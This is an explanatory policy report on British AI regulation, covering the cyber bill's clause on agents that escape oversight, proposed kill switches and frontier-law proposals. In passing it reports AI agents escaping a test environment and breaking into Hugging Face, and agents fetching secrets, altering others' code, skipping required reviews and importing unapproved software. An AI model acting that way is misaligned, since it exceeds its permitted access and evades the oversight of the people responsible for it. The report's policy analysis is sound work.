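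Byrne also asked whether the companies would accept such principles in practice, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published on the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that he had been speaking directly to the leading companies and that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

He announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, and set out a path to a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. 10 Downing Street also pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. AISI gives Britain some authority in these talks. Its American counterpart has about one-eighth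 of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. The United States may still be the hardest G20 member to persuade, because Trump called the risk of extinction a hoax in September.

Burnham did not promise a domestic frontier AI bill. The only bill Downing Street promised to pass was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and ministers had not yet decided whether it should cover government services such as the DWP's. Even if every G20 country signed a compact, Britain would still need an Act of Parliament before it could compel a developer to report an incident or let an inspector into its laboratory.

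## What do the AI provisions of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill do?

The bill's AI clause covers cyber incidents that happen because people have lost oversight or control of an AI agent. It would let the government gather information about such an incident and, on one account, inspect the company behind the agent and make it test its models. Ministers tabled the clause in October 2026 as an addition to the bill, which covers the security of hospitals, power stations and data centres and had been before Parliament for eleven months. The clause applies mainly after something has gone wrong, whereas Labour's promised frontier bill was about what developers do before they release a model. Commentators disagree about whether the clause gives ministers too much power or requires too little of developers.

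### What the bill was for

The government introduced the bill on 12 November 2025 to update the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require important organisations to secure their computer systems and report serious incidents. The 2018 rules cover operators of essential services in energy, transport, water, health and digital infrastructure, as well as online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing companies, according to *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a guide by the law firm Travers Smith. Westminster Brief reports that a minister told Parliament the government regulates only where it must.

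Ian Murray, the minister who opened the Commons debate on 6 January 2026, began with the cyberattack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals in south-east London (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Criminals attacked the company on 3 June 2024, and the hospitals had to postpone more than 10,000 appointments. The 2018 rules applied to the hospitals but not to Synnovis.

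The bill deals with that problem by letting regulators designate "critical suppliers". Before doing so, under the bill as introduced, a regulator had to find that the supplier served a regulated organisation directly and that disruption to the supplier would probably have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. The bill also covers data centres and many of the companies that run other firms' IT. Regulated organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The maximum fine, as introduced, was £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

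Part 3 of the bill would let ministers bring further sectors into scope, make new security regulations and issue a code of practice, and Part 4 would let them give directions on national security grounds, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026).

Much of the economy falls outside the bill. Cyberattacks stopped Marks & Spencer's online orders for weeks and closed Jaguar Land Rover's factories for more than a month, but neither retail nor car making is a regulated sector. Lord Birt, a crossbench peer, thought the bill too narrow and proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend adding sectors as threats changed, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The government rejected the idea.

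AI was a side issue in the bill at first. On 5 February 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative science spokesman, proposed that incident reports should state whether the incident involved a new kind of failure in an autonomous or adaptive machine-learning system. His amendment, set out in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), included failures whose effects had been prevented. Ministers tabled their own clause on AI incidents only eight months later, after AI agents had attacked real organisations.

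### The emergency shutdown power

Some parliamentarians wanted ministers to be able to switch off AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled a version of this power in the Commons, set out in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*. Ministers would have needed reasonable grounds to believe, among other things, that an important computer system had been compromised and that an AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused or contributed to this, whether or not the AI had acted autonomously.

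The idea resurfaced in the Lords, where Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed what the press called a "kill switch". Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported on 7 September that peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. The headline refers to the objection that British firms also needed to rely less on foreign technology.

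The government refused the amendment that month. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* summarises its reasons. Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and blocking access to models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere. Both points are true, and they are a good answer to anyone who expected the power to contain AI worldwide, but they are a weaker answer to Sobel's version, which concerned AI running in data centres. If a system in a British data centre were attacking a British hospital, a minister could usefully disconnect it even if copies survived abroad.

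TechRadar's contributor, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, made the more practical objection that shutting everything down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent, because large organisations run thousands of models, agents and outside services on shared infrastructure. He also cited more than 2,000 malicious packages that appeared in May on RubyGems, a public software library, and that researchers attributed to OpenAI agents. He argued that no shutdown power would have prevented that or Anthropic's incidents, and that companies could have limited the damage by knowing which passwords and network routes their agents could use. But an emergency power is meant to stop attacks in progress, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days.

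Ministers may also have needed the amendment less than its supporters thought. Part 4 already let them give national security directions, and these could perhaps include ordering a data centre to disconnect a system. Howse (2026) reported in the regulatory news service MLex on 4 September that ministers were separately exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. So they objected to a general off switch but had not ruled out narrower controls.

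### Narayan's speech of 12 October

Narayan set out the government's alternative at Imperial College London on 12 October. Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* reports that an OpenAI agent had recently breached Australian government defences, and that he thought a breach of Britain's was "likely, if not inevitable". The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions came six weeks later.

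Most of his measures needed no legislation. Three ministers would lead an urgent effort to find weaknesses in government systems with frontier AI before attackers did. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that officials had already used it in internal exercises to find more than 400 software flaws, which they then fixed. The culture department, the NCSC and AISI would work out how to respond to and contain incidents involving agents.

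Narayan also promised to amend the cyber bill to protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks. He said this would include identifying and reporting "serious incidents and near misses" and making sure serious ones could be properly reviewed. The official announcement was more tentative. According to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), the government would "explore" strengthening parts of the bill, look at how to identify and report near misses, and work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and operators.

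The AI minister told developers, "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). The companies had accepted much the same principle at Seoul in 2024, and the speech did not make it enforceable.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She told IT Pro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that incident reporting was only under consideration and might apply only to the "victims", the operators of essential services. A week later ministers tabled a clause containing a new regulatory power. Her point still offered a good test of that clause, which was whether it would cover AI developers or only those operators.

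### The clause and its passage through Parliament

The government tabled its amendment on 19 October to help it understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and stop them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow. The government also proposed sharing information internationally only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States.

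Jack Miller of the company HelmGuard gives the most specific published description of the trigger. In *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for LBC, he writes that the clause applies when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent has led to an incident, and lets the government collect information about the incident. Smith describes much stronger powers, under which ministers could inspect AI companies, test their platforms and require developers to test their models, with sanctions for those that refused.

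The accounts are compatible if Miller describes what triggers the clause and Smith describes the most that ministers could then do. The plan for secondary legislation makes this plausible, because regulations would determine how much of a broad power the government used. Ministers took a similar approach to chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act.

Parliament had little time to examine the clause. MPs had already debated the bill's principles, examined it in committee and passed it by 16 June, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Lords committee that scrutinises the powers a bill would give ministers had already reported in July. Smith complained that ministers had tabled the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, and expected the debate on Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to scrutinise it.

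After the Lords added the clause, MPs debated the bill again on 24 November. According to Miller, Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would capture, and he said he might have to write to her. The government had been explaining the clause in general terms for five weeks, so the minister should have had an example ready. The Hugging Face break-in was the obvious example, since many people regard it as the reason for the clause.

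The bill had apparently not received Royal Assent by the start of December. IBTimes UK reported that the government still planned to pass it as of 30 November, and IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* called it "upcoming" the next day.

### Does the clause give ministers power over AI companies anywhere?

Smith argues that an AI developer could fall within the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. She thinks this could apply even if the company had built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Most large organisations now use AI, so in theory the bill could cover nearly every leading developer in the world.

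The government's first draft of the test for a critical supplier would exclude many AI developers. An energy company that uses a chatbot to write letters can manage without it for a week. A regulator would have a better case for designating a developer whose model helped to run the grid. Designating an open-weight developer would be harder to defend, because a developer that puts a model on a public website may not be directly supplying the companies that download it. However, Part 3 would let ministers widen the scope of the regime later, and a future government might use that power more aggressively than this one.

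If Miller has described the trigger correctly, ministers also could not inspect a company just because it had trained a powerful model. They would need an incident first, which Labour's 2024 plan would not have required.

Any power over foreign companies would also have practical limits. Britain could put pressure on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which have London offices and many British customers, but it would have much less influence over a developer with neither. Ofcom faces the same difficulty under the Online Safety Act.

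Smith also worries that regulation will make developers slower to release models in Britain. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found 7 per cent of model releases were delayed or withheld in the UK compared with the United States, against 11 per cent in the EU. Delays matter for security as well as business, because defenders also use the newest models to find flaws. But the UK had no frontier law, so something else must explain its 7 per cent. A power that applies after an incident also gives developers little reason to keep a product out of Britain, because an agent that escapes from a laboratory can attack a British hospital whether or not the developer sells anything there.

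The broad reading is also hard to reconcile with what Narayan told MPs in July, that Britain owed its access to unreleased models to capability, not statute. If ministers believed that, they would have been reckless to claim sweeping powers over the same companies three months later. They may have changed their minds after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. They more likely meant to use the clause to investigate incidents, but drafted it broadly enough to alarm people who expect governments to use every power they have.

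### Does it put any duty on developers?

Miller thinks the bill does far too little. An agent at his own company tried to fetch secrets from its live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. Other agents there changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and brought in outside software without approval, and these actions were buried 50 to 100 steps into a task. He writes that under the bill, organisations would report a near miss like the attempt to fetch secrets voluntarily, if at all. Miller sees near misses as the early warning, and Narayan had said in October that he wanted to identify and report them.

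He also objects to the wording of the trigger, because "you can't lose oversight you never had". A company that never monitored its agent might argue that it had no oversight to lose. A court could well reject that argument, since the company would have failed to control its agent in any ordinary sense. But the wording invites a dispute, and would most benefit the companies that monitor their agents least.

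The trigger seems to exclude criminals who use AI deliberately. If the people who attacked the Department for Work and Pensions used AI tools that did what they asked, nobody lost control of the tools. The rest of the bill would still require regulated organisations to report such attacks, but ministers had not decided whether the bill should cover government services. The attack that made AI a national story in late November may therefore fall outside both the AI clause and the rest of the bill.

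On these accounts, a developer would have to cooperate with an investigation but would not have to report an escape, meet a standard for containing agents under test, or show AISI a model before release. The compulsory testing Smith describes comes closest to a continuing duty, but ministers would have to choose to impose it. TechRadar's contributor contrasts such emergency intervention with the EU AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess risks continuously, secure their systems and report serious incidents promptly.

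Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, had tabled three amendments on giving AISI statutory powers, citing the Hugging Face break-in. Ministers left AISI without statutory powers and took new powers themselves.

The two criticisms therefore conflict less than they appear to, because the clause may give ministers wide discretion over developers while requiring nothing of them until ministers use it. Smith is right to worry about how little Parliament scrutinised that discretion, and Miller is right that the clause does not give the public the warning system Narayan described.

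### An escaped agent in a hospital supplier's system

Suppose a laboratory in California is testing an AI agent's hacking ability. The agent escapes from its test environment, reaches the internet and breaks into the computer systems of a British company that processes blood tests for an NHS hospital. The blood tests stop for several days.

The hospital would have to report the incident because it provides an essential service. The blood-testing company would have to report it only if a regulator had designated it a critical supplier or the bill covered it in some other way. Each would report what it knew, which might not include that the intruder was an AI agent. The AI laboratory would be best placed to identify the attacker quickly, but neither Smith nor Miller describes a duty on it to report.

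Once officials knew, the clause would be relevant, because an agent that escapes from a test is a clear case of lost control. They could ask how the agent got out, what instructions it had and whether other organisations were at risk. On Smith's account, they could also inspect the laboratory, test its systems and penalise it for refusing. Smith's critical-supplier route would not help, because the laboratory never supplied anything to the hospital or the blood-testing company. The government would need a power that applied to the laboratory as the source of the attack. If the laboratory did not cooperate, ministers could turn to Washington, and the bill would still let them share information with it.

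Nothing in either account would have obliged the laboratory to isolate the test properly in the first place.

The answer changes if the agent is stopped in time, and it depends on where. If the laboratory stops the agent before it leaves the test environment, nothing happens in Britain and no British organisation has anything to report. Yet the laboratory might have learned that its safeguards nearly failed, which a regulator would want to know.

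If the agent gets into the blood-testing company's system and staff remove it before it does any damage, it is less clear whether the company must report the intrusion. Under the bill as it stood in August, an "incident" included an event capable of causing harm, even if it caused none. But the duty to report depended on how likely a serious effect was, according to the explanation of an amendment in UK Parliament's list. Howse reports that in September the government widened the range of data that organisations must consider when deciding whether to report. A company that removed the agent quickly could still reasonably conclude that it did not have to report the intrusion.

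| Where the agent is stopped | Who must report | What the AI clause would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Not before the blood tests stop | The hospital, and its supplier if the bill covers it | Questions about the loss of control; on Smith's account, inspection and testing too |
| Inside the supplier's system, before any harm | Perhaps nobody, depending on how likely serious harm was | Possibly questions, if officials learn of it and it counts as an incident |
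| Inside the laboratory | Nobody | Apparently nothing |

For data centres, the August text covered incidents that "could have had" a significant impact, words that Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative peer, wanted to delete. Under that text, the same agent, expelled just as quickly, might have led to a compulsory report from a data centre but not from the company that tests a hospital's blood.

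## What would the proposed UK frontier laws require?

The AI clause in the cyber bill would mainly apply after an incident. MPs, peers and researchers have proposed laws that would apply earlier, while a developer is training or testing a model. They disagree about how many companies to regulate, whether AISI should hold legal powers, and whether anyone should be able to stop a release. Nearly all the companies they want to regulate are American or Chinese, which is a problem for all the proposals.

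In 2024 and 2025 the press reported on the government's short bill. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, published a more detailed plan for a narrow law in September 2024. It produced the paper, *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, with people from industry, universities and civil society. They understood that the government was already drafting its bill, but they relied on press reports for the contents, so the paper adds little to the evidence that a text existed. In 2025 Ritchie and colleagues proposed a regulator for the most advanced AI development.

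Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, has twice introduced an Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. The Lords passed the first version, but it lapsed at the 2024 election, and the second lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in spring 2026. On 4 June 2026 he opened a Lords debate on the case for a cross-sector AI bill (Hansard, 2026). In September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill drafted by ControlAI, according to Mondaq (2026). Two parliamentary reports followed: *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, and *Guardrails for growth*, by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

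| Proposal | Who is covered | Duties before release | Who enforces | Power to stop a model | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short government bill, 2024 | A handful of frontier developers | Give models to AISI for testing, or disclose safety data | Never announced | None reported | No method announced |
| Tony Blair Institute, 2024 | Well-resourced developers of highly capable systems | Risk management and reporting | Ministers at first, or a new regulator | None among its recommendations | Rules consistent with those of the US and EU |
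| Ritchie and colleagues, 2025 | The most advanced AI development | Broad principles | A new, flexible regulator | None in their summary | They accept that British leverage is limited |
| Holmes's bill, 2023 and 2025 | Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI | A responsible AI officer, records of training data, outside audits | A new AI Authority alongside existing regulators | None explicit | Compatibility with foreign rules |
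| Sobel's bill, September 2026 | Anyone developing superintelligence or its precursors | A ban, with controls on precursors | The government | The ban itself | Britain would seek an international ban |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | Developers and users of AI generally | More responsibility for developers | It criticised the lack of a coordinating body | None reported | No mechanism in its summary |
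| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November 2026 | Developers of designated high-risk systems | Evidence of safety, open to independent checks | A new regulator, separate from AISI | Pause training, block release, suspend services | G20 cooperation and perhaps a treaty |

### Who would be covered

The Tony Blair Institute proposed regulating only developers with ample resources, because they can best bear the cost and the government could not police everyone who builds AI. It suggested the name "frontier-AI safety bill", since "AI bill" would imply that ministers had dealt with much more. It also warned that "frontier AI" was poorly defined, a serious weakness in a law that applies only to companies that meet the definition.

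Holmes's bill would apply to everyone from a leading laboratory to a shop with a chatbot. In June he spoke mostly about people already affected by AI, such as young job applicants rejected by software without their knowledge. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had similar concerns, including the profiling of prisoners, facial recognition in public places and software that picks out workers for discipline. Most of these systems do not need a frontier model, so a law limited to the most powerful models would not cover them.

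The human rights committee also thought developers had far too much freedom to pass legal liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often less powerful and worse placed to spot a fault. DSIT had made the same point in 2024 with its example of the accountancy firm. A law that made the developer liable would not need to define the "most powerful" models, because liability would depend on who was at fault. But courts award damages after the harm, so liability would do little to prevent the disasters a frontier law is meant to stop.

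Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by what it could do. It would ban any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can displace, subvert or "render ineffective relevant human authorities in the exercise of their functions". A developer could not escape this ban by finding a way to train the same system with less computing power, as it might if the law limited computing power instead. But nobody can test a system against the definition until the system exists, and by then a ban may be too late. The definition may also cover too much. A model that could break into a police force's computers and shut them down arguably meets it, and AISI has already found that one model can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own.

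The bill's practical effect would therefore depend on its controls on "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to superintelligence. The government would have to monitor and restrict these.

The bill's second reading was scheduled for Friday 13 November. MPs usually consider private members' bills on Fridays, but those low on the list often get no debate, and a single MP can then block them by objecting. The government did not support the bill, and Mondaq expected it to make little progress. It is unclear whether MPs debated it on 13 November.

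### What developers would have to do before a release

The government's short bill would have left AISI to find a model's faults. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would instead make developers of designated high-risk systems provide evidence for their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access, according to the Society for Computers & Law. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. The rules would also apply during development, so they could cover tests like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from in July.

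Probably no developer could meet a strict version of this test. AISI's directors told Burnham in November that existing safety techniques had significant limitations. A regulator that demanded proof of safety might have to block every new model, while a lenient one might accept well-written paperwork. The committee partly addresses this by asking ministers to define which harms are unacceptable and how much risk to allow. That is the first of the committee's ten gaps, and the rest of its scheme depends on filling it.

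The committee also thought no single kind of law would be enough. It wanted targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The general duty resembles the duty of care behind the Online Safety Act. Such a duty could cover dangers that nobody foresaw when Parliament passed the law, but companies would not know how much prevention was enough until a regulator or a court told them.

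Some of the ten gaps concern people rather than models. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gave evidence on 13 October, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee heard that contracts and financial penalties can discourage staff from raising concerns, and it wants protected channels for whistleblowers. Requiring these channels could be one of the more useful duties, because an inspector who sees only a finished model will not know whether the company ignored warnings while building it.

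The Tony Blair Institute proposed lighter duties. It started from the Seoul commitments but advised ministers not to copy them into an Act, because not all of them would work as legal requirements. Expert bodies would set the thresholds, test methods and terms of access. Developers would also face monitoring and incident reporting after release, since many risks depend on who uses a model and for what.

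AISI would share the testing with private assessors, who would do much of the work. The government could encourage a market by promising to buy their services. The committee also thinks Britain could export such testing. However, an assessor might hesitate to fail a developer that pays its fees. California has already passed a law that creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

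Based on the evidence in 2024, the institute judged that frontier systems posed limited cyber, biological and national security risks. It concluded that these did not justify restrictive rules and advised the government not to rush. The incidents of July 2026 have weakened that case, at least for cyber security.

Holmes's bill would require companies to appoint AI officers, keep records of training data and allow audits by accredited auditors. These duties would help a rejected job applicant or an author whose work a company had copied. The duties would do little about the risks that AISI studies unless the auditors looked for dangerous abilities.

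### Who would enforce the law

The simplest plan would be to give AISI legal powers, since it already has the technical skill. The LabourList article of December 2025 proposed this, and wanted AISI to enforce a ban on pursuing superintelligence. The business committee wanted AISI to remain a technical body, as did the Tony Blair Institute, which feared that AISI would lose the trust its work depends on if it became a regulator.

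The institute wanted AISI to be legally independent instead, citing the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The government set up the centre in 2018 and meant it to become independent, but it never did, and the institute thought this had made the centre less effective.

Lionel Tarassenko, the crossbench peer, made a similar case in June. He had proposed a private member's bill to make AISI an independent statutory body that would test models before and after release and advise Parliament as well as ministers, but the bill was unsuccessful in the ballot that decides which peers' bills get priority. He warned that a future government that shared Trump's view of AI could repurpose or close the institute overnight. Seven weeks later, Burnham moved it to the Cabinet Office by announcement. The move may well have helped AISI, but a hostile government could abolish it just as freely.

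Under the business committee's plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. This would settle who decides when AISI and a company disagree about a model, which no law currently does. Contributors to the Tony Blair Institute's paper disagreed over whether to create a regulator immediately or give ministers interim powers. Interim powers would be quicker to introduce, but a minister seeking a company's investment might also have to penalise that company.

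Ritchie and colleagues wanted their regulator to work from broad principles. Parliament might, for example, require developers to keep control of any model under test, and the regulator would judge whether each company's precautions were good enough. Such a law would not go out of date when the technology changed. But it would need a regulator that understood the technology almost as well as the companies did, and few people in Britain have that expertise.

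The same people may advise the government, fund research and work for AI developers. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah questioned how Matt Clifford could remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which spends public money on AI research, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. A frontier regulator would need strict rules on such conflicts from the start.

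Several Conservative peers opposed a single AI regulator in the June debate. Mark Harper, a former minister, wanted a short law that would make existing regulators apply common principles. Toby Young argued that red tape would favour large companies that can afford compliance departments. He also cited Anthropic's referral of Claude Mythos Preview to AISI as evidence of a commercial incentive to put safety first. His point about compliance costs is reasonable, but his example is weaker now, because three months later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to partners without giving it to AISI.

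Holmes asked the minister, Baroness Lloyd, what would happen in a field with no competent regulator. She replied that consistency was not always the most important principle, which did not answer his question. The Tony Blair Institute had named educational technology as a field without a competent regulator, and frontier model development is another.

### Who could stop a model

Under the business committee's proposal, a regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a deployment, and suspend a service whose risks the company could not control. Companies can already take these steps themselves. On 30 November Dario Amodei said Anthropic was delaying the next stage of development of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, the Associated Press reported. But a company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals, and a regulator could impose the same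 limits on all of them. The regulator could also act when a company was confident in its model but AISI was not.

A power to stop releases would need an appeal process. The committee said companies, the public and Parliament were entitled to know who set the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them. A mistaken order could delay a developer by months in a market where models quickly become outdated. But if an appeal suspended the order, a dangerous model could be on sale before a tribunal heard the case. A sensible compromise would be to let urgent orders take effect at once and review them quickly.

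Timing matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. The committee wanted stronger safeguards for these releases. The Tony Blair Institute thought open release had greatly benefited research, and in 2024 it wanted the government to meet a high standard of evidence before restricting it. These positions are compatible if a regulator intervenes only when tests reveal a severe danger.

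### How Britain could bind a foreign developer

A regulator in London could order OpenAI to suspend a service for British customers but could not easily stop a training run in Texas. Ritchie and colleagues thought Britain had limited international leverage because it lacked America's direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets, and China's economic weight and technological dynamism.

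A law that applied to models trained in Britain would be easy to justify but would achieve little, since most frontier training takes place abroad. Sobel's proposed ban on development has this limitation, which is why his bill also calls for Britain to lead an international effort. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban in the United States, where it would apply to most of the leading Western developers. According to The Week, Tom Ough argued in UnHerd that Britain could gain leverage by building on open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres. More training in Britain would bring more models under British law, but companies could train elsewhere if they disliked the rules.

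Conditions on sales are more promising. A law could require any company offering a frontier model to British users, directly or through another firm's cloud service, to notify the regulator and appoint a representative in Britain. The EU already requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative there. The company would then submit its safety evidence and give AISI access a fixed number of days before the British launch, which could go ahead unless the regulator objected in that time. A company that ignored the rules would face fines based on worldwide turnover, and a court could order cloud companies to stop supplying the model in Britain. Most of these tools already exist in the Online Safety Act.

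Sales conditions would not cover harm done by models that are not on sale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so a rule about British launches would not have applied to them. Parliament could address this by attaching some of the conditions to the company instead of the product. To sell any frontier model in Britain, a developer would have to contain its experimental models properly and report escapes, wherever its laboratories were. In a similar way, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency already inspects foreign factories that make drugs for British patients. AI laboratories would be harder to inspect, because inspectors would want to see trade secrets and models that the American government may regard as strategic assets.

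Sales conditions would also not cover a Chinese developer that published its model for free and had no business in Britain. The law could still apply to British companies that host the model or build it into their products. This would give ordinary customers some protection, but it would not protect against a criminal who downloaded a copy. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said in September that Britain needed access to both Chinese and American models, according to LBC's *The UK 'needs access' to US and Chinese AI models*. AISI can test a Chinese open-weight model as soon as it is public, but that is too late to prevent its release.

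### Would companies keep their models out of Britain?

The main argument against sales conditions is that developers might launch late in Britain or not at all. The research Smith cited on delayed and withheld releases suggests a small effect. Even if EU regulation caused the whole gap between Britain and the EU, the effect would be four releases in every hundred. However, the figures do not show how important those releases were, and companies might be more willing to skip Britain because it is a smaller market than the EU.

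Guy Black, a Conservative peer and deputy chairman of the Telegraph Media Group, offered a counterexample in June. The Competition and Markets Authority had imposed binding requirements on Google's search business, and Google had just announced that it would give publishers worldwide more control over their work. He took this as evidence that large technology companies would not leave because of proportionate regulation. This is encouraging, but Google has a very large search business in Britain to protect, and changing how it treats publishers is less of a burden than delaying a flagship model.

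Britain could also lose AISI's early access. A company that resented a new law might give AISI only the access the law required, a few days before the British launch. Ministers could reduce this risk by leaving early access voluntary and using the law to set a minimum.

The voluntary system has not prevented this loss either, since Anthropic refused to submit Mythos 5.1. Some companies might resist a statute, but they can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement at any time.

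American requirements may also reduce the extra cost of a British law. In early June Trump signed an executive order on vetting new models before release. Wendy Alexander, a Labour peer, told the Lords that the order compelled companies to submit their models. John Taylor, a non-affiliated peer, called it voluntary and asked ministers to make a British version mandatory. Taylor's reading fits later events better, since Google was still giving the American government early access voluntarily in September.

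California may go further. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and for a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, Random Lengths News reported. He also wants the state to be able to limit the use of AI to build its successors. These recommendations were not yet law, but California could enforce such rules more easily than Britain because several leading developers are based there. If California adopts them, a British regulator could accept much of the same evidence.

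The companies have asked for some of these duties themselves. The principles for legislation that Amodei published in November overlap heavily with the business committee's plan. A company that has publicly called for these duties would find it awkward to leave Britain over them. It could more plausibly object to the committee's proposed power to halt training.

A modest law based on British sales seems worth the risk. It would require notification, safety evidence, incident reports and a short testing period before launch, and would include a power to suspend dangerous services in Britain. It would control what happens in American laboratories only if Parliament also attached conditions to the companies, and those conditions would be the most likely to cause a dispute with Washington.

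Many politicians would rather start with an international agreement. Young suggested writing AI rules into trade agreements, starting with the United States and based on First Amendment principles. Ed Davey wanted a global treaty and a safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Martin Rees, the astronomer and crossbench peer, told the Lords that nuclear inspection works because building a bomb needs large, conspicuous facilities, whereas the makers of computer viruses are much harder to control. Frontier training also needs large data centres, so his objection applies less to inspecting developers than to policing everyone who uses their models.

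In September, more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, supported a Finnish-led call for mandatory pre-release testing of frontier models. Britain, the United States and China did not, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Darren Jones, who had served in Starmer's Cabinet, thought ministers wanted to stay in step with Washington partly because AISI has special access to American models. He urged Burnham to sign anyway and to broker an agreement with the United States on how mandatory testing would work.

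Burnham has since proposed four principles for the G20, but he has not promised to put them into British law. Khan (2026) wrote in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "principles are not laws." The business committee wanted ministers to work on an international agreement and a domestic bill at the same time, and insisted that the negotiations must not delay domestic safeguards. It asked them to publish their G20 objectives within three months, by mid-February 2027.

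## Do frontier-only laws fare worse than broader ones?

Frontier-only laws can pass quickly. California, New York and Illinois each enacted one within about ten months, while the European Union took more than three years to pass its broader law. But the state laws required much less of developers than California's first attempt would have, and Britain's similarly modest plan never reached Parliament. A law's breadth seems to matter less than how much it requires and who can force a decision on it.

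### The arguments for each kind of law

Bereaved families helped to pass the Online Safety Act, but a frontier-only law has no similar group behind it because the worst harms it is meant to prevent have not happened. A minister who postpones it disappoints some researchers, campaigners and MPs, but there is no immediate visible effect. A broader law gives authors, trade unions, parents and rejected job applicants their own reasons to support the same bill, and a government that dropped it would have to answer all of them.

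The allies need not agree about what matters most. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued in *Bridging the gap* (2021) that people worried about present harms and those worried about future ones could support the same AI policies for different reasons. But they may not defend each other's clauses. A union that joined a campaign to stop unfair dismissal by software, for example, might accept a weaker testing duty in exchange for a stronger rule on dismissal.

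The opposing argument is that each subject added to a bill also brings opponents, and often an unresolved dispute. More departments and committees have to agree, and the hardest question can delay all the others. A frontier-only law affects a handful of rich companies, many of which already do some of what it would require.

Regulating only a few companies has political drawbacks as well as advantages. Frontier developers are a small group with a lot at stake, and the economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why such groups organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Although California's first frontier bill was narrow, it revealed "unlikely divisions and alliances" in universities, industry and government, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024).

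A frontier-only law also covers few companies only while few can build the most powerful models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that if frontier work spread beyond a handful of companies, AISI might lack the expertise to evaluate it all. Enforcing the law would then take more inspectors, and more businesses would have a reason to oppose it.

There is little direct research on whether combining subjects helps AI laws to pass. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a related worry, that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, in survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they found that reading about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks without making them less concerned about immediate ones. The experiments could not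 test whether the two subjects compete for parliamentary time, which is limited.

| Law | Scope | Time from proposal to outcome | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
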